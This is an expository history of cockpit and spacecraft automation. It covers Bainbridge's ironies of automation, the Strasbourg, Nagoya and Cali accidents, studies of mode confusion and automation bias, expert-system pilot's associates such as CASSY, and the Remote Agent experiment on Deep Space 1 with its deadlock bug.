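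An experienced operator changes the output of a plant with a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and makes it oscillate. Someone who has only watched for months may perform more like the novice. Knowledge also fades without use, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute for practice. An operator who takes over suddenly also lacks a picture of the current situation. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An emergency leaves no time for this, and the job needs more skill than usual because something has already gone wrong.

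Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Laboratory studies had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can alert operators to a problem, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators write down readings does not help much, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. And if a computer is used because it decides faster and more accurately than a person, the person cannot check each decision as it is made.

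Bainbridge found difficulties with most of the obvious remedies too. A simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. Deliberate failures might keep operators alert, but they would also stop trusting the system. She was firmer on a few points of design:

- Automation should fail obviously. A controller that keeps correcting for a growing fault can hide it until it is beyond control.
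- If a person must check a computer's decisions, the computer should reach them by a method and at a speed the person can follow, even if that is less efficient.
- If a failure can become dangerous within seconds, the response has to be automatic.

Bainbridge's last irony was that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest spending on training, because their operators get so little practice. The argument applies especially to pilots, because they cannot shut down an aircraft in flight when they are confused, as operators often can with a plant.

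Bainbridge's argument is about what happens when automation fails or surprises people, and is not a case for flying by hand. She cited an experiment in which people controlled a single simple task better manually but did better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies her method to human factors, her own profession. Specialists in the field use training, procedures and automation to suppress variation in how people work, yet these measures depend on people adapting them to the situation. Wiener and Curry had already seen a small example of such adaptation in pilots who switched off the autopilot on their own initiative to stay in practice.

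### Strasbourg, 1992

The same autopilot knob or number can mean different things in different modes, which can lead to mode confusion. This probably happened on 20 January 1992, when an Air Inter A320 crashed while approaching Strasbourg at night and in cloud, killing 87 of the 96 people aboard. The captain had 162 hours on the A320, according to the Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), and the co-pilot had 61, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives.

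The pilots had prepared for a different approach and had to change their plan late. The new plan called for a descent at an angle of 3.3 degrees. Pilots could give the A320's autopilot either an angle or a vertical speed, using the same knob and display window for both and a button to switch between modes. According to the FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, the window showed "-3.3" for the angle and "-33" for a descent of 3,300 feet per minute.

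The Air Inter A320 that crashed near Strasbourg was descending at 3,300 feet per minute, when the normal rate would have been about 800, according to the University of Bielefeld's *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*. It hit a mountain at 2,620 feet, where it should have been at about 4,300. The crew probably believed they had selected the gentle descent they had discussed, but the investigators could not prove this. They considered it quite probable that the crew had misunderstood the mode or set the wrong value, and very improbable that the control panel was faulty. They also looked into the same captain's report, a month earlier, of another A320 descending at 5,000 feet per minute, which neither the airline nor Airbus could explain.

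The cockpit displays showed the active mode, height and rate of descent, which was enough information to catch the mistake. But radar guidance had brought the aircraft in to the left of its intended path, and both pilots were concentrating on that. They had never flown together, communicated poorly, and left out several required callouts. The aircraft also had no GPWS. Air Inter had rejected the device after trials in the 1970s produced many false alarms. The airline had started buying equipment for its A320s but had not begun to install it.

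Airbus later changed the window to show "-3300". The Commission of Investigation also wanted the target value shown on each pilot's main flight display, so that pilots would see the value they had set on the panel again among their flight instruments. European certification conditions already required a clear indication of the active mode, and a button's position did not count as one. A small label can meet that requirement and still be easy to overlook, especially when the number displayed is close to what the pilot expects.

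### Nagoya, 1994

In a go-around, a crew abandons a landing, adds power and climbs away. On the Airbus A300-600, a pilot starts one with levers on the throttles. On 26 April 1994, a China Airlines co-pilot was flying an approach to Nagoya by hand when he accidentally triggered these levers at about 1,000 feet. The FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R* describes how power increased and the aircraft levelled off above its glide path. The captain noticed and told the co-pilot to disengage the mode and get back down. The co-pilot pushed the control column forward. He also engaged the autopilot, which came on in go-around mode and commanded a climb.

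The column moves the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the rear of the tailplane. The autopilot could also tilt the whole tailplane, or stabiliser, which has about three times the elevators' area. As the co-pilot pushed the nose down, the autopilot moved the stabiliser the other way until it reached its limit. For a while the two movements largely offset each other, which hid the growing conflict. The co-pilot tried to relieve the heavy force on the column with the trim switch, but the switch has no effect while the autopilot is engaged.

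At about 700 feet the autopilot was off again, but the stabiliser stayed where it was. The aircraft had slowed, and a protective function added power to prevent a stall. Because the engines hang below the wings, the extra power pushed the nose up further. The captain took over without knowing the stabiliser's position, could not get the nose down, and decided to go around after all, which added still more power. The nose rose to about 53 degrees, the aircraft stalled, and 264 of the 271 people on board died.

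The crew's mistake was different from the probable one at Strasbourg. The captain knew that go-around mode had come on, but he and the co-pilot evidently believed that a firm push on the column would overcome it. A push of more than 15 kilograms disconnected the autopilot in most modes, but not in land or go-around mode. The operating manual warned of this, but the Japanese investigators found the passage unclear.

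Airbus had known about the problem. Crews had got into similar struggles in 1985 and 1989, and in June 1993 Airbus issued a modification to make the autopilot disconnect in go-around mode above 400 feet. It classed the change as recommended, not mandatory, and China Airlines put it off until the computers needed other maintenance. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996) lists twelve causal factors, including the design of the levers, the missing warning and the classification of the modification. The FAA's account describes the inquiry as focused mainly on crew error, which understates its scope. The commission concluded that training could only partly prepare pilots for functions that they seldom use and have to understand under stress, and it asked the French authorities to review the design.

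### Cali, 1995

On the night of 20 December 1995, an American Airlines Boeing 757 from Miami crashed into a mountain while descending towards Cali, Colombia. Four of the 163 people on board survived, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1996), a letter from the US accident investigators. The crew had accepted a more direct approach to a different runway, which left them little time to prepare.

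The pilots programmed the FMS to fly directly to Cali, which removed all the intermediate points from their display. One of these was Tulua, the beacon where the approach began and where the controller expected a report. The next beacon was Rozo, which the chart identified by the letter R. A pilot entered R and accepted the first beacon on the list that appeared. In the database, R meant Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá on the same radio frequency, and Rozo was listed only under its full name.

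The aircraft turned left, towards Romeo and the mountains. US Deadly Events' *1995 — Dec 20, American Air 965 crash, incorrect approach vector, Buga, Colombia* reports that 87 seconds passed before the crew selected a heading and started to turn back. When the GPWS sounded, they added power and pulled up, but did not retract the speedbrakes, the wing panels they had raised to descend faster.

The pilots had intended the autopilot to follow the programmed route, and it did, but they were wrong about where the route went. Strictly speaking, this was not mode confusion, so better labelling of modes would not have helped them. A map that made the change of course obvious before anyone accepted it might have helped.

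The Colombian authority, Aeronautica Civil, put the crew's planning and decisions first among the probable causes, which also included their failure to go back to basic radio navigation when the FMS became confusing. The Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 757-223 N651AA, Wednesday 20 December 1995* reproduces the contributing factors, including the vanished points and the mismatch between database and chart. The advice to use basic navigation is sound, but it runs into the problem of taking over that Bainbridge had described. The pilots had lost track of their position, which they needed to know before they could navigate by radio beacons.

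### What pilots know about their modes

Accidents cannot show how common such misunderstandings are. To look for them in pilots who had not crashed, Nadine Sarter and David Woods, then at Ohio State University, surveyed 135 airline pilots about how the Boeing 737-300's FMS had surprised them. They then had 20 experienced 737-300 pilots fly a simulated flight with many events designed to test their understanding, in an experiment published in 1994.

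The pilots handled routine tasks well. Most difficulties came in unusual situations where they had to know which mode was active and what it would do next. When the experimenters had them abandon a take-off early in the roll, for example, most did not disconnect the autothrottle, which could have pushed the throttles forward again. Later, Sarter and Woods had 18 A320 pilots fly a full simulated flight, and mode errors still occurred. Pilots now also had more chances to intervene too late, or not at all, when the automation started something by itself.

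The samples were small, and the researchers chose situations that would expose gaps, so the results do not give an error rate for ordinary flights. But they make it hard to blame the Strasbourg and Nagoya crashes only on unusually weak crews. In 2007 Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens added eye tracking to a study of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots. The pilots looked at the basic flight instruments much more than at the mode display, and they often missed automatic mode changes. They sometimes read the display without working out what it meant for the aircraft, so making the mode labels brighter would solve only part of the problem.

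### Missed failures and the false engine fire

In human-factors research, complacency means checking a machine less than one should because it usually works. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh studied it in 1993 with a desktop flight task. Volunteers handled tracking and fuel management by hand while an automatic routine monitored the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions, and they had to step in whenever it missed one. The routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions for some volunteers, while for others its reliability switched between high and low every ten minutes.

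Volunteers caught 82% of the failures that the automated routine missed when its reliability varied, but 33% when its reliability was constant. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. In a second experiment, where monitoring was their only task, volunteers caught almost all of the failures, so trust alone does not explain the result. In the first experiment, they seem to have given their attention to the manual tasks that still needed it, which automation is partly meant to let people do.

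Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied monitoring, objected that a missed failure does not prove complacency, because someone who divides attention perfectly among several displays will still sometimes be looking elsewhere when a fault appears. To call a person complacent, a researcher needs to know how often an ideal monitor would have looked. The laboratory machine was also far less reliable than any autopilot, missing one malfunction in eight even at its more reliable setting. *Collaboration with Automation* (Drogoul and Palanque, 2024) describes a machine-learned detector of runway debris with a similar miss rate, which found 1,566 objects and missed 215. The experiment's findings may therefore apply better to people who supervise such learned systems than to airline pilots, who may wait years for an autopilot to fail.

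A machine's reports can also mislead people. In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied 25 airline pilots in a simulator for both forms of automation bias, missing problems (errors of omission) and following wrong indications (errors of commission). The pilots missed about half of the automation failures that affected the flight, such as a new altitude or heading that did not load correctly.

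The test for errors of commission was a false message reporting an engine fire. The other signs of a fire were absent, and the engine instruments were normal. All the pilots who received the message shut the engine down. That may be defensible, since a twin-engined airliner can fly on one engine and an ignored fire can destroy it. About two-thirds later remembered at least one supporting indication that had never appeared, which is harder to excuse. If a false message can make pilots remember evidence for it, telling them to check other instruments is a weaker safeguard than it seems.

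The pilot study had no group that worked without automation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick included one in a 1999 experiment with 80 students and a simpler task. Students with an imperfect automatic aid responded correctly to 59% of the events it failed to point out, compared with 97% for students with no aid. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the experimenters had told them the gauges were reliable. In a later study by Mosier and her colleagues, two-person crews made about as many of these errors as pilots flying alone.

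### Losing the picture

Mica Endsley, an engineer who studied pilots, divided situation awareness into noticing the relevant facts, understanding what they mean and predicting what will happen next. In 1995, she and Esin Kiris tested whether automation reduces it. Volunteers made route decisions in a simulated car-navigation task, either unaided or with increasing amounts of help from an expert system, which then failed. At the highest level of automation, the system made the decisions and the volunteers watched. The expert system was AI in the older sense, unlike the equipment in the three accidents.

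People who had been watching a fully automated system took longer to make their next decision than people who had worked manually. They had noticed the facts about as well but understood them less. The information on the screen had stayed the same, so Endsley and Kiris attributed this loss of understanding to the change from making decisions to observing them. The loss was smaller with partial automation. The experiment supports Bainbridge's mechanism, but its task, choosing a road, is much slower than recovering a climbing A300, so it doesn't give a response time that a cockpit designer could use.

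Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in 2004 that "complacency" and "loss of situation awareness" are often just new names for the error they are supposed to explain. An investigator sees that a pilot missed something, concludes that the pilot had lost awareness, and then gives that loss as the cause. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that researchers can measure these states separately from the errors and use them to predict performance. Both arguments have merit, because Endsley and Kiris measured awareness with questions about the situation, while an accident report usually has to infer it from the crash.

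### Stages and levels of automation

In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed a way to decide how much to automate. They divided any task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. For decisions they used a ten-point scale that Sheridan and Verplank had drawn up in 1978. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, at level 5 it acts if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 10 it acts and ignores the person.

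The final descent at Strasbourg divides up like this:

| Stage | How the A320 and its crew did it | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Acquire information | Sensors measured height, speed and position | High |
| Analyse it | Instruments showed the rate of descent, and the pilots had to judge whether it was safe | Low |
| Choose an action | The captain chose the angle | Low |
| Carry it out | The autopilot flew the descent | High |

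Designers could then assess at each stage how a change would affect workload, awareness, complacency and skill, and how serious a failure would be. The proposal favoured extensive automation of information handling. When a wrong decision could be disastrous, it favoured machines that advise and leave the choice to a person.

In 2014, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments to test the underlying trade-off. More automation improved performance while the system worked and, less clearly, reduced workload, but it worsened situation awareness and performance after a failure. The harm was most likely when automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. This matches the advice from 2000, though most of the evidence came from laboratory tasks. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning later found no such trade-off among professional operators in realistic nuclear-plant simulators.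 Professional crews may compensate in ways that students cannot, or the studies may have included too few crews to detect a modest effect.

Dekker and Woods made a more basic criticism in a 2002 paper. They argued that such schemes treat a task as something a designer can divide up and assign, when each new machine changes the work that remains. Strasbourg is an example. Nothing in the table failed, since the captain chose a sensible angle and the autopilot accurately flew the instruction it received. The error probably arose between those two rows, when the decision was entered with a knob that had two meanings, and the scheme has no place for that step.

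A level of automation also does not settle who is responsible, so Drogoul and Palanque classify seven kinds of collaboration by who has control, authority and responsibility. In one, the system is an assistant and the person supervises it. In another they are equal partners, and later in the list the roles reverse. Their scheme makes clear that a supervisor who has stopped following events is still responsible for them, but it does not include a way to keep that supervisor informed.

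### Remedies

In 1991 Charles Billings, a physician at NASA's Ames Research Center, set out what he called human-centred automation. He argued that pilots must be in command because they are responsible for the safety of a flight, and that to command they have to be involved and know what the automation is doing. The automation should therefore behave predictably and let the crew monitor it, and pilots and machines should each have information about the other's intent. The Honourable Company of Air Pilots' *The Future Flight Deck* quotes his advice that "simplicity, clarity and intuitiveness" should be among the cornerstones of design. Wiener had similarly argued that pilots needed a more active part in controlling the aircraft, with computers supporting their decisions.

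These principles would have counted against the autopilot at Nagoya, which moved the stabiliser against the pilot's inputs without a clear warning. They give less guidance when they conflict. A display that keeps the crew fully informed may also overload them, and Billings's insistence that pilots remain in command is hard to reconcile with the A320's envelope protection, which they cannot simply override.

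Crew resource management (CRM) training teaches crews to use everyone and everything available to them, including how to share tasks, question a decision and speak up to a captain. It grew out of a 1979 NASA workshop, held after accidents in which a crew member had known of the danger but failed to get the captain to act. United Airlines started the first full programme in 1981. Investigators of the Strasbourg and Nagoya crashes found that both crews had coordinated poorly, and recommended more CRM training.

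Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 accounts of CRM training in 2001. Trainees generally liked it, learned from it and behaved differently in simulators, but the evidence was not enough to show whether it prevented accidents. The Cali accident suggests a limit to such training, because the investigators thought well of American's programme but concluded that even a superior one could not guarantee good teamwork under stress. Two pilots who cross-check each other can still share a wrong belief if both got it from the same display.

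After Nagoya, the FAA set up a team with European regulators and academics to examine how crews and automation worked together in all current airliners. The team studied design, training, operations and regulation, with particular attention to autopilots that could put an aircraft badly out of trim or let its speed become hazardous. Its 1996 report made 51 recommendations. The team found weaknesses across manufacturers in how crews managed automation and in their awareness of modes, speed and terrain. It also criticised the regulators for having too few human-factors specialists to judge the designs they were approving.

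Regulators took years to write much of this into the rules. The authorities ordered the A300 modification within months of the Nagoya crash, but the FAA did not rewrite its general autopilot regulation until 2006. The new version covers what happens when a pilot pushes against an autopilot that is still engaged.

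## Expert systems built to assist pilots, 1983 to 2000

In 1983 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) started Strategic Computing, a large programme of AI research. According to Forecast International's *AUSA 2025 and AI Piloting* (2025), one of its aims was a Pilot's Associate that would help with every decision and plan in a fighter cockpit. The designers wanted software that could work out what the pilot was trying to do and help accordingly, whereas the airliner automation of the time carried out whatever mode the crew had selected, even if, as at Strasbourg, they had probably meant something else. The designers planned to build the Pilot's Associate from expert systems, also called knowledge-based systems, so it was AI in the older sense, as were the similar assistants that followed.

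Engineers called this kind of assistant an electronic crew member. In 1987 US Air Force staff described the idea at two meetings in Britain, and both audiences asked whether the pilot would always be in charge and why the aircraft would still need a pilot. The talks led to a series of workshops. *The Human-Electronic Crew* (Taylor and Reising, 1995) contains the papers from the third, held in Cambridge in 1994. The aircrew there accepted an electronic crew member as long as it never surprised them and they stayed in command. Hammer, Small and Zenyuh similarly proposed that the system should follow the human's lead, behave predictably and never seize control, and that the crew should always be able to turn it off.

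Pilots who keep command still have to decide how much to delegate, and two studies at the workshop had different results. Nine British aircrew who watched a demonstration of a Mission Management Aid readily gave it responsibility for fuel and timing, but nearly all resisted giving it the same responsibility for the aircraft's position or its defences against radar and missiles. In an American simulator study by Olson and Lynch, every pilot let the electronic crew member fly the aircraft as soon as the workload rose. But a person was playing the electronic crew member, so the study is better evidence of what pilots would delegate to a capable colleague than to software.

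### The Pilot's Associate

DARPA paid for the Pilot's Associate and managed it jointly with the Air Force. Two teams, under Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas, worked in parallel. Robson, Fairbanks and Shorthose (1995), in *Feasibility Study into an Intelligent Flight Path Monitor*, describe the five parts of Lockheed's version:

- Systems Status monitored the aircraft's own equipment.
- Situation Assessment interpreted what the sensors detected outside.
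- The Mission Planner worked on the overall plan for the flight.
- The Tactics Planner worked on responses to immediate threats.
- The Pilot-Vehicle Interface controlled the displays, received the pilot's commands and told the other parts what the pilot seemed to intend.

The planners needed that estimate of intent to give useful advice. If a pilot has decided to slip past a missile site, plans for attacking it are a distraction. The software had to work out which plan would explain the pilot's actions, a task called intent inference. This is difficult because the same action can belong to several plans. A sudden descent could be the start of an attack, an escape or a landing.

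Christopher Miller and Victor Riley of Honeywell, who worked on later versions, claimed that the demonstrations at the end of the programme were the first time anyone had seen such an associate working.

### From a detected threat to the pilot's decision

The US Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate adapted the idea for a two-seat attack helicopter, in a five-year, $80 million programme. Its software contained a model of every task the crew might perform, with the conditions that start and finish each one. An intent estimator compared the crew's actions with typical patterns for these tasks. Miller (1999), in *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface*, works through a two-minute scenario in which the helicopter meets an unexpected enemy on its way to an objective:

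1. The software combines the sensor reports into one picture. The new threat activates a task named "actions on contact".
2. The displays change to suit the task. Threat symbols replace navigation symbols, and the map zooms in on the area around the enemy.
3. The crew manoeuvre to avoid detection, scan the area and report what they have found. The estimator infers that they intend to attack and activates the attack task.
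4. The system recommends a firing position and shows how it scores on nine Army criteria. It places this window where it will hide as few threat symbols as possible.
5. The crew decide whether to use the position. If the software has misread their intentions, they can correct it with four small buttons on the instrument panel. These show the current phase of the mission, the main task of each pilot and the main task of the associate. Pressing them lets the pilot enter a different task.

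The estimator could also make up for gaps in the sensors. They could not detect rifle fire, for example, but the software could infer that the helicopter was under attack if the pilot began to swerve, swing the weapons round and talk on the radio.

Miller and Riley had expected pilots' intent to be harder to follow in a helicopter than in a fighter. A helicopter can slow down, stop and hover, so its crew can do things in many different orders, and its two pilots often trade tasks. Miller and Riley therefore put more emphasis on the crew's goals, which may be clear even when the exact plan is not.

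### What the helicopter crews reported

Four two-pilot crews tested the associate in a Boeing simulator in February and March 1998. Each crew flew 14 short scenarios and four full missions, half with the associate and half without it. The crews had the same advanced sensors and equipment throughout, so the test separated the value of the associate from the value of better equipment.

On a 100-point questionnaire, the pilots rated their workload at 46 with the associate and 57 without it. They also rated their effectiveness on missions about half a point higher with it, on a five-point scale. They could turn off any of the automatic display functions, but all eight pilots left every function on throughout the full missions.

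The simulator tested intent estimation for only one task, actions on contact. On a scale where 4 meant "frequently", the pilots rated how often the software recognised this task when it should at 4.15. They rated how often it mistakenly activated the task when they meant to carry on past a threat at 2.40, between "seldom" and "now and then". The developers planned to improve how the software behaved during a deliberate attack, when the crew had gone looking for the enemy and did not need displays meant for a surprise encounter.

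Miller suggests that the pilots tolerated these mistakes because the system was predictable and the buttons showed them what it had inferred. That is plausible, since a hidden estimate could cause much the same trouble as a hidden autopilot mode. But the published results were opinions, and the developers were still analysing the performance measurements. Pilots may also like an aid without noticing when it is wrong. In Riley's experiments with a simple computer game, more than a third of the airline pilots kept using an automatic aid throughout its failures, which resembles automation bias.

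### CASSY

The University of the German Armed Forces in Munich worked with the manufacturer Dornier to develop the Cockpit Assistant System (CASSY) for airliners. An airline crew's intent was probably easier to infer, because the crew follows an agreed flight plan and published procedures.

Gerlach and Onken, two of CASSY's developers, explained its method at the Cambridge workshop. CASSY used the flight plan and a model of normal piloting to calculate what the crew should do next and how far the height, speed and heading could vary. If the aircraft strayed outside those limits, the crew had either made a mistake or changed their plan. To tell which, CASSY compared their behaviour with stored patterns, such as abandoning an approach or flying around a thunderstorm. If one matched, it began to revise the flight plan. Otherwise, it warned the crew.

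Robson and colleagues, consultants who studied CASSY for Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, saw it use a further safeguard in a simulator. After CASSY selected the most likely intention, it prompted the pilot to confirm or reject it. After a simulated engine failure, it displayed several new routes in different colours, and the pilot chose one by voice.

In June 1994 CASSY flew for eleven hours on a German research aircraft, including trips to Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hannover in busy airspace. Two pilots flew with it, and Lufthansa pilots observed and sometimes took the second pilot's role. Gerlach and Onken report that it detected the pilots' errors, both deliberate and accidental, and that its wrong warnings were infrequent and never critical. They do not give a count. Even if there were no critical false warnings in eleven hours, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that they occur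 less than about once every four hours, using the arithmetic for software testing.

The two accounts differ on how well CASSY handled instructions from air traffic control. Gerlach and Onken write that it could process any instruction it received during the flights, but Robson and colleagues call this the weakest part of the system. Without a data link to the controllers, CASSY had to get each instruction from the pilot's spoken reply, and its speech recogniser correctly recognised 85 to 90% of commands at the first attempt. A misheard instruction could make correct flying look like an error, even if CASSY's model of the pilot was good. Some of the flight tests used a simulated data link, which may explain part of the difference.

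### Why none of them entered service as designed

Computing speed was one of several obstacles that developers and assessors recorded at the time. Forecast International lists real-time processing among the problems the Pilot's Associate had to overcome. In 1994, software designers at the Cambridge workshop said that many parts of an electronic crew member existed but that nobody had integrated them, and people still questioned whether the complete system could run in real time.

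The knowledge bases were another obstacle, and Miller and Riley thought they were perhaps the largest. Engineers had to write the same tactic in different forms for the planner and the displays, keep the versions consistent, and revise them whenever tactics or equipment changed. Such rules are also brittle, meaning they may give poor advice, or none, in situations their authors did not foresee.

Honeywell tried to reduce the work of adding tactics to the associate with machine learning. When a pilot in a simulator reached a known goal by a method the associate lacked, a program analyzed why the method had succeeded and turned it into a general plan. This cut the time to add a tactic from about a week to an hour. But the program had learned only one branch of the associate's knowledge, mainly how to defeat missile sites. Pilots also differed so much in their preferences and procedures that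 Miller and Riley thought it would be impossible to field one general associate for all of them.

Verification was a further problem, especially for civil aircraft. CASSY's developers had built it to demonstrate the technology, without the quality-assurance procedures that certification requires. Well-documented procedures for developing knowledge-based systems did not yet exist. Testing was also difficult because the database was extremely large and the system might meet an even larger variety of situations. Robson and colleagues noted that no authority had yet certified an AI system for safety-critical use. Work with Dornier produced a cost estimate of £20 million to £50 million for a commercial version of CASSY.

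These obstacles are well documented, but that does not prove they were the reason the air forces and airlines did not buy the systems. The end of the Cold War is another possible explanation. Taylor and Reising attribute a four-year gap between workshops to the government reorganisations that followed it, but they do not say that it ended any of the aircraft programmes.

The Pilot's Associate may also have done much of what DARPA wanted without entering service. *The Pilot's Associate* (1987) states that one of the program's objectives was to test speech processing, knowledge-based systems and parallel computing in a realistic application. On that view, the program's end in 1992 was partly the completion of a research project.

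Flying a sound aircraft into the ground was one of the main dangers that CASSY might have reduced, but a simpler alternative was about to go on sale for around $54,000 a unit. This enhanced ground proximity warning system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map. Robson and colleagues concluded that a broader assistant would probably add little to it in many such accidents. They thought a broader assistant could still help catch mistakes earlier, but an airline could get much of the benefit from the warning system, which did not have to infer what the pilot intended.

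### What survived

CASSY's developers built a military version for transport crews, the Crew Assistant Military Aircraft (CAMA). *The Cognitive Cockpit Assistant Systems CASSY/CAMA* (Onken, 1999) reported simulator tests of CAMA and a plan to fly it the following year. CORDIS, the European Union's research database, describes a 39-month project on flight management systems that drew on experience with CASSY and two other programmes. It worked on functions such as negotiating a flight plan with air traffic control. *A UAV Pilot's Associate* (2009) proposed using the American technology to help people who fly drones from thousands of miles away.

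Miller later worked with Raja Parasuraman on a way to avoid much of the guessing. In a 2007 paper, they proposed that people should delegate to automation by calling a named play, as a sports captain does. A person supervising several drones might call a play for searching an area and let the software choose the aircraft and routes, or set some of those details themselves. As in the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, the person and the software share a model of tasks and subtasks, but the person states the intention, so the software does not have to infer it.

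Parasuraman, Miller and colleagues had tested a simple form of this in 2005, with volunteers who supervised up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag. The volunteers did better with both plays and direct control than with only one of them, although their workload rose slightly. In another of the experiments, flexible interfaces improved performance with four robots but not with eight.

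Brittle knowledge is still a problem with called plays, because somebody has to write a suitable play in advance. Calling a play also takes time, which a pilot under fire may not have. The helicopter associate could respond to a swerving aircraft before the crew had told it anything, which a system that waits for a play to be called cannot do.

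## Spacecraft and rovers that plan their own actions, 1999 to 2026

The pilot's assistants of the 1980s and 1990s had to guess what a busy crew wanted. Spacecraft controllers can say what they want days in advance, but they can't step in quickly when something goes wrong. A signal takes roughly 4 to 24 minutes to travel one way between Earth and Mars, according to Buntz (2026) in *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars*. A controller who sees a rover sliding towards a rock is seeing what happened that many minutes ago, and a command to stop will take as long again to arrive.

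Controllers usually send a spacecraft a timed sequence of commands. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) describes how a large, skilled team writes out each command with its time and checks that the list breaks no known operating rule. This works while the spacecraft is in the state the team expected. After a fault, the spacecraft usually has to wait for controllers to resolve the problem.

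Controllers can instead send the spacecraft goals. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) gives the example of telling a spacecraft to photograph certain asteroids during the next week and thrust 90% of the time. Software on board works out the commands and can revise them after a fault, so the controllers don't know in advance exactly what the spacecraft will do and when.

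### Remote Agent

NASA's Ames Research Center and Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) built Remote Agent to see whether Deep Space 1 could plan its own actions. The probe was launched in October 1998 to test 12 new technologies. Remote Agent was AI in the older sense, with no machine learning, and had three main parts.

The planner and scheduler turned goals into a plan. One goal was to spend an hour a day on navigation, which required photographing asteroids. The camera had to be on and pointing at them, so the planner added a turn if the spacecraft was facing elsewhere. Another goal was to run the ion engine for up to 12 hours. The rules required a standby period before and after thrusting, a constant heading throughout and 2,416 watts of power. The planner kept adding activities until the plan satisfied every rule, and backtracked when it reached a dead end. Planning took 50 to 90 minutes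 on the probe's 20 MHz processor.

The executive broke each activity into commands and sent them. It treated a goal as a state to maintain, so if the camera switched off when the plan needed it on, the executive would try to turn it on again.

The diagnosis system, Livingstone, used a model of how each component behaves when it works and when it fails. After every command, it predicted the sensor readings. If the actual readings differed, it searched for the most likely combination of failures that would explain the difference. For example, if the executive turned on the camera and the switch sensor read "off" while the camera was drawing current, a broken sensor would explain both readings, but a broken switch would not explain the current. Livingstone then recommended the easiest repair, such as resetting a device or using a backup. If no repair worked, the executive dropped the plan, put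 the spacecraft in standby and requested a new plan from the planner.

General models were meant to be less brittle and easier to update than the if-then rules of the pilot's assistants, but people still had to write the knowledge down. Each of Remote Agent's three parts had its own team of modellers, so an engineer who wanted to know how it handled the camera had to talk to three people.

The mission's managers could shut Remote Agent off with a single command. Testing it was hard because the most realistic test equipment ran in real time and was in heavy demand. The team completed only ten tests in four weeks on one such testbed, so it ran most tests on cruder simulators. It still could not test every case, because the planner might have to replan at any of the 172,800 seconds in a two-day experiment. Engineers identified 25 moments at which the structure of the plan would change and ran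 88 tests around them, which exposed two new bugs. They also found that the planner would fail to produce a plan in time for about 0.5% of starting times, and prepared a contingency procedure for such failures.

As the flight approached, a review board became reluctant to allow any repairs. It rejected six of the last ten proposed changes because nobody had time to retest the whole system after each one. The team often preferred to work around a known bug, since fixing it might introduce an unknown one.

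### The deadlock

Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on 17 May 1999. Its planner soon began searching differently than it had in ground tests, which alarmed the team until they found that the spacecraft had a different file of asteroid targets. Bernard and colleagues admit that their discomfort resembled the objections of autonomy's critics. The plan was correct. When the team simulated a camera switch stuck in the "on" position, Remote Agent made a new plan to work around it.

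By about seven the next morning, Pacific time, the ion engine should have stopped, and it was still running. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues later traced the fault through the code in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*. The executive ran several threads, sequences of instructions that share a processor and take turns. Two of them, A and B, woke each other with signals:

1. A checked a counter to see whether B had sent a new signal. It had not, so A's next step was to sleep until one arrived.
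2. Before A went to sleep, the processor switched to B.
3. B sent its signal. The counter went up, but A was not yet asleep, so the signal woke nothing.
4. The processor switched back to A, which went to sleep without checking the counter again.
5. B waited for a signal from A, which A could send only after waking.

This is a race condition, an error that appears only when events happen in an unlucky order. It left the threads in a deadlock, each waiting for the other. The rest of the software kept running, so the telemetry looked normal, but the executive never reached the command to stop the engine. To prevent this, the check and the sleep should have been inside a critical section, a stretch of code that other threads cannot interrupt.

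The spacecraft was in no danger. The executive still accepted direct commands, so the ground team used them to gather information before ending the run. By then the experiment had met about 70% of its objectives. The team had found the cause by late Tuesday afternoon and soon had a patch. In JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), Nicola Muscettola, one of the developers, credits the software with listing possible reasons for its own bug. According to the technical reports, which give the software less credit, telemetry showed that plan execution had stopped and people worked out why.

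Overnight the team designed and tested a new six-hour experiment. The mission's managers accepted it on Wednesday but refused the patch, which had been tested too little. They judged the same timing very unlikely to recur within six hours.

The second run, on Friday 21 May, included three simulated failures. Remote Agent reactivated an electronics unit, correctly traced a fault to a sensor rather than the device it measured, and switched to other thrusters when one stuck shut. A real fault also occurred when a message about the ion engine never reached Remote Agent, leaving it with a wrong record of the engine's state. The error was harmless, and the run met the remaining objectives.

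The developers could therefore claim to have met 100% of their objectives, but these were capabilities to demonstrate and included no target for reliability. Each of the two runs, which together lasted 35 hours, had an unplanned software fault.

### What testing missed and model checking found

According to Muscettola, the team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing the deadlock. If those runs had matched flight conditions, the team could have claimed with 95% confidence that the deadlock occurred in fewer than about one run in a thousand. But the tests could not control when the processor switched threads, which depends on the operating system and whatever else is running. The team had also tested the models of the spacecraft much more than the reasoning engines that used them.

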